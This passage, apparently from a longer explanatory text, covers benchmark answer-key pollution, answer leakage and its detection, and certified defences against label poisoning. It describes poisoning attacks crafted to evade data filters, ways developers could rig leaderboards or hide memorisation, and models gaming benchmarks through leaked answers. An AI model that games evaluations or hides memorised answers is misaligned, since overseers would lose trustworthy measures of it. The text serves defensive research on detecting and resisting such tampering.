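A question whose key was falsified to favour B should have low or negative discrimination if most other strong models agree with A. The polluter could avoid this by choosing questions on which several strong models share B's mistake, but that would raise their scores too.

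Once reviewers have confirmed a list of wrong keys, they can also check which models those keys favour. Land and Bikel found that comparable models matched the flagged keys in their preference benchmarks 38% of the time. At that rate, the probability of matching 11 out of 11 by chance is about one in 42,000. But a real list would also contain accidental errors. If 40 of those were added to these 11, B would match about 26 of the 51 wrong keys, or 51%. About one model in 25 would match that many by chance, so the test would give little reason to suspect B.

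### Models as markers of their own tests

After a question is flagged, someone still has to decide whether its key is wrong. Developers increasingly leave much of that work to language models, the same kind of system the benchmark grades. If the models share a mistake, their agreement may lead developers to replace a correct key with the mistaken answer, which the benchmark will then score as correct. This problem could affect Land and Bikel's 95% figure, because GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious questions, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that this does not rule out errors that all the models share.

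The number of errors an audit finds also depends on which model checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of 450 suspicious comparisons in a test set of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were before calling a label wrong, so a developer could make five times as many corrections by relying on Gemini alone as by requiring all three models to agree.

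Models can miss errors that people find. Guo had an annotator label pictures from ImageNet-A, another set of difficult pictures, without seeing the existing labels. This put the error rate at 10%. Two vision-language models found errors in only 4% of the pictures and missed most of the errors the annotator found. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro likewise found more broken tasks than the software agents did.

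Sometimes a model has written the answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a test of medical calculations in which GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin when extracting a value from a patient's notes, so a model that made the same mistake would have been marked correct.

One way to limit the circularity is to have models flag items for review and let people decide the answers. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a test of word meanings that was checked this way. A panel of models flagged 363 items, and human reviewers changed the label of 211. If the models had made the corrections themselves, they would also have changed the 152 labels that the reviewers kept.

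Reviewers should answer the question before they see the key, since people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. They also need to check some unflagged questions, as Northcutt and colleagues did, to estimate how many errors the screen missed. The choice of which questions to audit can also introduce bias. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's own model often failed, so it could find faults that lowered that model's score but not faults that raised it. If B's developer audited only B's failures, the audit would miss all 11 false keys in the earlier example.

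Expert review is slow, and it isn't conclusive. ImageNet's expert reviewers took 67 seconds per picture, compared with five seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers, and initially disagreed on 23% of the pictures. SWE-bench Verified contained faulty tests even though three experts had reviewed each task.

A version record helps reviewers detect changes made to an answer key after release. Epoch's changelog for FrontierMath gives the date of the correction and the number of problems corrected or removed in each part of the benchmark, and links to the old version. If a publisher also keeps the old keys, a reviewer can compare the two versions and recalculate every model's score under both. Eleven changes that all moved points from A to B would then stand out. The record doesn't help if the key was false from the start. Land and Bikel also found errors that benchmark makers had copied from older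 datasets without rechecking, so a complete record would have to trace each question to its source.

### What leaked answers do to a score

A polluter who cannot change the key can try to give a model the answers. Suppose that the model has memorised the answers to a random share k of the questions. It gains only on those it would otherwise have got wrong, so its score is

score = a + k(1 − a).

A model with a true accuracy of 60% scores 68% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers. A model with a true accuracy of 55% that has memorised just over 11% of the answers will outscore a 60% model that has memorised none.

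A model that has memorised the answer key, including its errors, can score above 1 − e, the limit for a perfect model that has not seen the key. An implausibly good score on faulty questions is therefore a sign of leakage. OpenAI first noticed the problem in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced that parameter.

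This leak was probably accidental, because the bug reports and their fixes had long been public and developers train on such code. But a developer could also cheat by deliberately training on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of election rigging. Many leaderboards combine several datasets, so the paper models each dataset as a voter and each AI model as a candidate. The developer "bribes" a voter by training on that dataset.

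Gordienko and colleagues measure a leaderboard's robustness by the smallest number of datasets a developer has to train on to come first. If the leaderboard ranks models by their average score on ten datasets, for example, a developer who trails by 1.9 points needs to gain just over 19 points on one dataset. That is easy if the model scored 60% on that dataset and can memorise the remaining answers. They prove that when a leaderboard ranks models by how often each beats the others, finding the smallest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This gives limited protection, because a developer can cheat with any set that puts their model first, even if a smaller one exists.

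### How to detect leaked answers

The simplest precaution is a marker string, or canary, a long random sequence that the publisher puts in every benchmark file. Honest developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Anyone can later ask a model to complete the string. The chance of guessing 32 random digits is 1 in 10^32, so a model that completes such a string has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. OpenAI recommends filtering by these strings and protecting published benchmarks with passwords.

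Marker strings help mainly against accidental leaks. A filter will miss questions copied into a forum post without the string, and someone who wants to cheat can remove the string before training. A model that reproduces the string may also not have seen the answers, since it could have learned the string from a web page that quoted it without them.

Researchers can also test whether a model has memorized the questions themselves. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task and its reference solution and let it change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much specific information the replies contained, and another checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

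In some cases, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the code that fixed the bug. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference repair. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected, so its results prove that leakage occurred but do not show how much it raised any model's score.

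A model's failure to recite benchmark answers is weaker evidence about whether they leaked. The model may benefit from answers it can't repeat word for word, and a developer can rephrase the questions before training or teach the model to refuse requests to recite.

Wrong answer keys allow a test for memorisation that does not depend on exact wording. A model that has memorised a wrong key will repeat it, while one that knows the subject should usually give a different answer. If a model is 90% accurate and its mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong answers, it should match a random wrong key about 3% of the time. It would match at least five out of 20 by chance only about once in 2,400 tries. Errors in real keys are often plausible mistakes that models make too, so a model's match rate has to be compared with other models' rates rather than with this 3%.

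Land and Bikel made that comparison and found one clear outlier. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model ranked high on a public leaderboard, matched 78% of the flagged keys in preference benchmarks, against 38% for comparable models. Its developers trained it on 40 million comparisons from public sources, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. They may also have selected data or model versions that did well on those benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell these explanations apart because the training data are not public, and they did not claim anyone had cheated.

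The corrections to the word-meaning test served the same purpose. If models had memorised the old public labels, their accuracy should drop on the items whose labels had changed. This check would miss a model that had learned the correct answers from another leaked copy. A publisher could also plant a few wrong answers in the public key and grade with a private one. A cheat might remove the planted answers by checking the public key with another model before training on it, but this would also remove some of the unintentional errors that reveal memorisation.

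A fresh test of the same kind and difficulty can reveal memorisation without anyone inspecting the model itself. A model that has memorised the old answers should do worse on the new questions, but a lower score alone is weak evidence of memorisation. When researchers collected new test pictures using ImageNet's original procedure, all models scored lower, which suggests that the new pictures were harder or different. It is therefore more useful to compare one model's drop with the drops of other models. Suppose a model falls from 85% on 1,000 old questions to 77% on 1,000 new ones, while other models lose two percentage points on average. The extra loss of six points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

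This comparison can fail if all the models have seen the old test, because their scores will then drop by similar amounts. Fresh questions stay fresh only until somebody publishes them or a developer collects them from the requests that testers send to its model. Keeping the questions private delays this but makes the publisher harder to check. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, so outsiders cannot check the answer keys for the other 326.

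## Defences that do not depend on spotting the pollution

Every screen described so far has to recognise polluted items, and a polluter who knows the screen can look for items it misses. A high detection rate against past attacks therefore doesn't limit the damage from the next one. Some defences instead limit how much a given number of false labels can change a model's answers, even if nobody finds them. Records of where data came from can also prevent some kinds of tampering before training starts.

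### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets through and loses some for each change he makes to it. He disguises a message only if he can get it through by losing less than he gains. In the paper's experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 units and each added word lost him one, so he would add up to 20 words.

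The filter's best reply is to work out which disguises the spammer would choose. For a message x′ that looks legitimate, it calculates

P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

summed over every spam message x that the spammer would have turned into x′. The cheapest disguise contains nothing unnecessary, so undoing any one of its changes would make the message look like spam again. The filter can check for this property.

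They tested the idea on mail from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of these before the spammer reacted and all 481 after he added words. The filter designed to anticipate his changes missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When he replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the new filter missed 164.

These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer always picks the cheapest disguise. If he added two or three unnecessary words, his messages would no longer fit the pattern. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tampered with the training data, which a developer worried about pollution can't assume.

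When the game was repeated over many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The innocent words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so he stopped using them, and they then looked innocent again.

### Defeating five filters with one attack

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, let the polluter attack the training data itself. He could add examples amounting to 3% of the clean data, and the developer then deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. The researchers designed attacks to pass five filters and ran each filter separately. The filters looked for examples with one of these properties:

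- a large distance from the class average;
- a large distance from it along the line between the two class averages;
- a high training loss;
- a large distance from the nearest neighbours;
- a large component outside the main directions in which the data vary.

By adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the training set, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron e-mail from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. For the spam filter, this took only about 124 poisoned messages.

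To pass the neighbour and loss filters, the polluter places his examples close together. They are then one another's neighbours, and training strongly pushes the model to fit them all, which lowers their loss. Clustering does not work against the two filters based on class averages, because so few examples hardly move an average. Against those filters, he searches for the most harmful examples within the distance the filter allows.

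Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the filter, a polluter can do as much harm to common linear classifiers with copies of just two examples, one per class, as with any larger and more varied selection. Deleting exact duplicates would not stop the polluter for long, since he can add a little random variation to each copy.

The polluter in these experiments had considerable advantages. He knew the clean training data and the test set, and could invent whole examples instead of only changing labels. When Dey and Islam restricted their polluter to changing labels, he found very few flips that could pass a neighbour test. The polluted e-mails were also lists of word counts, and the words might not form sentences, so a human reader could have noticed them.

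Koh and colleagues' attack on a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s had almost no effect. They cite an earlier proof that the two filters based on class averages, used together, protect this dataset against small amounts of pollution. Filters can therefore offer a guarantee for some datasets, but these same filters gave little protection to the spam data.

Few backdoor defences are tested rigorously before publication. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet. Researchers almost never tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues re-tested selected defences on harder data and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, the defences performed substantially worse than their published results.

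The review is less informative about screens than its size suggests, because nearly 60% of the defences it covers examine or repair a finished model, and fewer than 5% work purely on the data before training or combine several stages.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that guarantees how many false labels an answer can withstand. It works as follows:

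1. Sort the training pictures by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and deal them out in turn to k groups.
2. Train one model on the labels of each group.
3. Have all k models classify a new picture, and return the answer with the most votes.

A picture's group does not depend on its label, so a polluter who flips the label affects only the model trained on that group and changes at most one vote.

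Suppose that 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 for "truck", 90 for "deer" and 10 for other classes. The most damaging flip moves a vote from "truck" to "deer" and closes the gap by two. After 30 such flips, the vote is tied at 120 each. If "truck" wins ties, the answer survives 30 flips. If "deer" wins ties, it survives only 29. In general, an answer with n1 votes against n2 for the runner-up survives

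(n1 − n2 − t) / 2

flips, rounded down, where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 if it doesn't.

The guarantee also covers labels that were already false when the developer got the data. If up to 29 of them are false, the models still give the answer they would have given with the correct labels, and the developer doesn't need to know which ones are false. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee is only that the false labels didn't change it.

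The table shows the results when the polluter can change only labels. The last column gives the number of flipped labels at which at least half of the test pictures are still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Flips withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.6% | 485 |
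| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 97.1% | 25 |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 1,000 multiplies the guarantee by about 16 and lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 models, each one learns from only 50 labels and is right 76% of the time on its own. They are this accurate because they share visual features that another network learned from all the pictures without using the labels. For comparison, the ordinary classifier that Dey and Islam trained on correct labels was 92.6% accurate, though it used a different network.

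The models can safely share features only if the polluter cannot tamper with the pictures. Otherwise, each model has to learn everything from its own group. On CIFAR-10, 50 such models were 70.2% accurate and withstood nine added or removed pictures. Altering a picture counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers only four alterations.

The guarantees are also small compared with some attacks. The 392 flips on CIFAR-10 are 0.8% of the labels, while FLIP, the label-only backdoor, changed 1% to 3% for its strongest results. An attack of that size could still fail, because the guarantee assumes that every flip takes a vote from the correct label and that the polluter aims all the flips at one picture. The number of flips guaranteed against can't exceed half the number of models, however the votes are split.

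*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also applies to backdoors if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. The models vote on the picture containing the trigger, and the polluter must still change enough votes to alter the result.

Training the 1,000 CIFAR-10 models takes about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time spent on the shared features. The method would be much harder to use for a chatbot. Each of 1,000 language models would learn from a thousandth of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them for every reply. Voting also requires the models to choose from a fixed list of answers, whereas a chatbot writes free text, and two models seldom write the same paragraph.

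### Larger guarantees from fewer models

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests a limit on what any defence can achieve. If a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only N/n polluted ones, up to a constant factor. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if its models need as few examples as possible to learn. With 50,000 pictures in groups of 50, N/n is 1,000, and voting can withstand at most 500 flips. The conjecture is unproven, and a constant factor leaves room for considerable improvement.

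Some of that improvement comes from better calculation. Levine and Feizi assumed that a single false label always changes a model's vote, but when a model is trained on thousands of labels, it usually takes more than one. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand and combines the results.

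Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the leading answer wins ties. The polluter has to change four votes to overturn it. Under the old assumption that one flip can change a vote, the answer is sure to survive only three flips. If each vote takes 20 flips to change, the polluter needs 80, so the answer survives 79.

To find the number of flips per model, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a type of classifier that they can analyse exactly. With two classes and strong limits on the influence of any one example, its answer depends on

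Σ y·Q,

summed over the training examples, where y is an example's label (+1 or −1) and Q measures its similarity to the new picture. The polluter's best plan is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer, one after another, until the sum changes sign. Counting those flips gives the exact guarantee.

With a related classifier, ten models on CIFAR-10 withstood a median of 219 flips, and 1,000 models withstood 173. On MNIST, 12 models withstood 356 and 1,200 withstood 82. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had better guarantees than any group of models. On CIFAR-10, one such model was still guaranteed to classify some pictures correctly after 1,000 flips, whereas Levine and Feizi's method could guarantee none beyond 500.

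These medians cover only correctly classified pictures, so they are not directly comparable with Levine and Feizi's. The calculation is also exact only for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks. For a real network, the error shrinks as the network gets wider. The results are still good evidence that splitting the data into ever smaller groups can weaken the guarantee, and that there are other ways to get a strong one.

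### Adding random flips on purpose

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses random label noise to guarantee that a few deliberate flips can't change a prediction backed by a large majority. The prediction is the one that most classifiers would give if many were trained on the same data, each with a new set of random flips in which every label has probability q of being flipped. A few deliberate flips make little difference among so many random ones.

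For two classes, let p be the winning answer's share of the classifiers. The answer cannot change as long as the number of false labels is at most

r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · ln(q / (1 − q))].

With q = 0.3 and a 99% majority, r is 4.8, so up to four flips cannot change the answer. Raising q to 0.4 with the same majority increases that limit to 19. However, more noise makes the classifiers disagree more, which lowers p, so the developer has to choose q to balance the two effects. A slower calculation roughly doubles the number of flips the method can guarantee against for a given majority.

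Training thousands of classifiers would take too long, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels:

output = α1·y1 + α2·y2 + … + αn·yn.

The weights α depend on the pictures but not on the labels. A standard inequality therefore limits how often random label flips could reverse the answer, so there is no need to train the noisy classifiers. This makes the guarantee certain instead of very likely. The features describing each picture have to come from a source that the false labels could not affect, as in the tests that used DINOv2.

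In a test on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, 23 or fewer well-chosen label flips were enough to change an undefended classifier's answer on over 99% of test pictures. The smoothed classifier was guaranteed to answer correctly on 81.3% of them with up to 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered half of the test pictures at up to 175 flips, less than half the number that partition voting later achieved.

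In all these proofs, the polluter may choose different flips for every test picture, so the guarantees are especially useful where each individual decision matters. Rosenfeld and colleagues give loans and parole as examples, since high average accuracy does not protect the person whose case the polluter targeted.

### Training against chosen flips

A developer can also train the model on deliberately false labels, as Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach propose in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025). Their method, FLORAL, is set up as a game in which an attacker flips the labels of the most influential training examples and a support vector machine is then trained to classify accurately despite the flips. In their experiments, FLORAL stayed more accurate than other robust methods as the number of flips increased, and it held up against several attacks from earlier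 research. They also tested it alongside RoBERTa, a language model.

FLORAL gives no proof. Mohgaonkar and colleagues class it with data filters as an empirical defence, meaning that the evidence for it comes from the attacks people have tried. Partition voting, smoothing and the exact calculation for a single model do give a proof that no choice of flips up to the stated number can change an answer. A developer who expects more false labels than these guarantees cover may still prefer FLORAL, because it can work in practice without a proof.

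### Content that changes after somebody has listed it

None of these methods stops a polluter from changing the data. Lists of web addresses are especially vulnerable, because the content at an address can change between the day somebody compiles the list and the day a developer downloads the content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* calls this split-view poisoning. One example is buying lapsed domains from LAION-400M's list. The compilers of many such lists had made few or no checks on the domains, and some domains had been available for anyone to buy for months. The researchers looked for signs that anyone was already using the attack and found none.

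A cryptographic hash can prevent this kind of substitution. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. The compiler of the list stores each picture's hash next to its address and caption. The developer downloads the picture, calculates the hash again and discards the picture if the hashes differ. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can then remove pictures from the dataset but can't replace them.

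However, websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which also changes the hash. A strict check therefore discards many harmless pictures, and more as the list ages. Perceptual hashes avoid this by giving similar pictures similar values, but they would probably also accept a picture that a polluter had altered too slightly for people to notice, for example with Nightshade.

When a list has no hashes, the developer can check when each domain last changed owners. If somebody registered a domain after the list came out, its content may no longer be what the list's compiler saw. This check doesn't detect pictures changed by a domain's original owner.

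### Unchanged does not mean true

Hashes protect only against changes made after they were calculated. If an annotator labels a picture of a truck "deer" and the publisher then hashes the picture and label together, every later check will succeed because the false label hasn't changed. Similarly, a hash of a Wikipedia snapshot gives no protection against false edits made just before the snapshot. Including only edits that have survived for several days would help more, because moderators would have time to undo the false ones.

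A hash is also only as trustworthy as the place where the developer gets it. A polluter who can edit the published list can replace a picture's hash along with its address. To prevent this, the publisher can sign the list digitally with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact list, but the list could still contain false information, or the key could have been stolen.

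Signatures are more useful against false labels when each annotator signs their own. If a developer finds that one annotator has lied, they can use the signatures to find every other label signed with the same key, then remove or recheck them all. The annotator can't later deny having supplied those labels. This works only if keys are hard to get, since a polluter with 50 keys has the same advantage as one with 50 accounts.

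### False sources, dates and licences

Metadata about origin can be false from the start. The source address is the easiest field to check, because the developer can visit it, but it shows only where a copy is now. Somebody can make a false caption seem better sourced by reposting it on a respectable-looking site.

Dates matter to developers who prefer older text, for example to avoid machine-written pages. A site owner can put any date on a page, so a polluter could write an article today and date it 2015. An independent web archive provides better evidence because the site owner can't backdate its records. If the archive stored the page in 2015, the page existed by then. The lack of an archived copy proves little, since archives miss many pages.

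A false licence usually doesn't change what a model learns, but it can expose the developer to legal claims. Someone can upload another person's photograph and mark it as free to use. Nothing in the file reveals this, so the developer has to search for earlier copies and find out who published them. A polluter can also mark other people's freely licensed pictures as restricted, which leads developers who respect licences to leave out usable pictures.

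Content Credentials, an industry standard that Adobe and Microsoft helped to found, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. The record makes it harder to pass off an edited picture as an original, but a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake scene. Many websites strip the record when users upload pictures, so a developer can't treat its absence as a sign of pollution. Someone can also add the tag "beach" to a signed photograph of a car park without breaking the signature.
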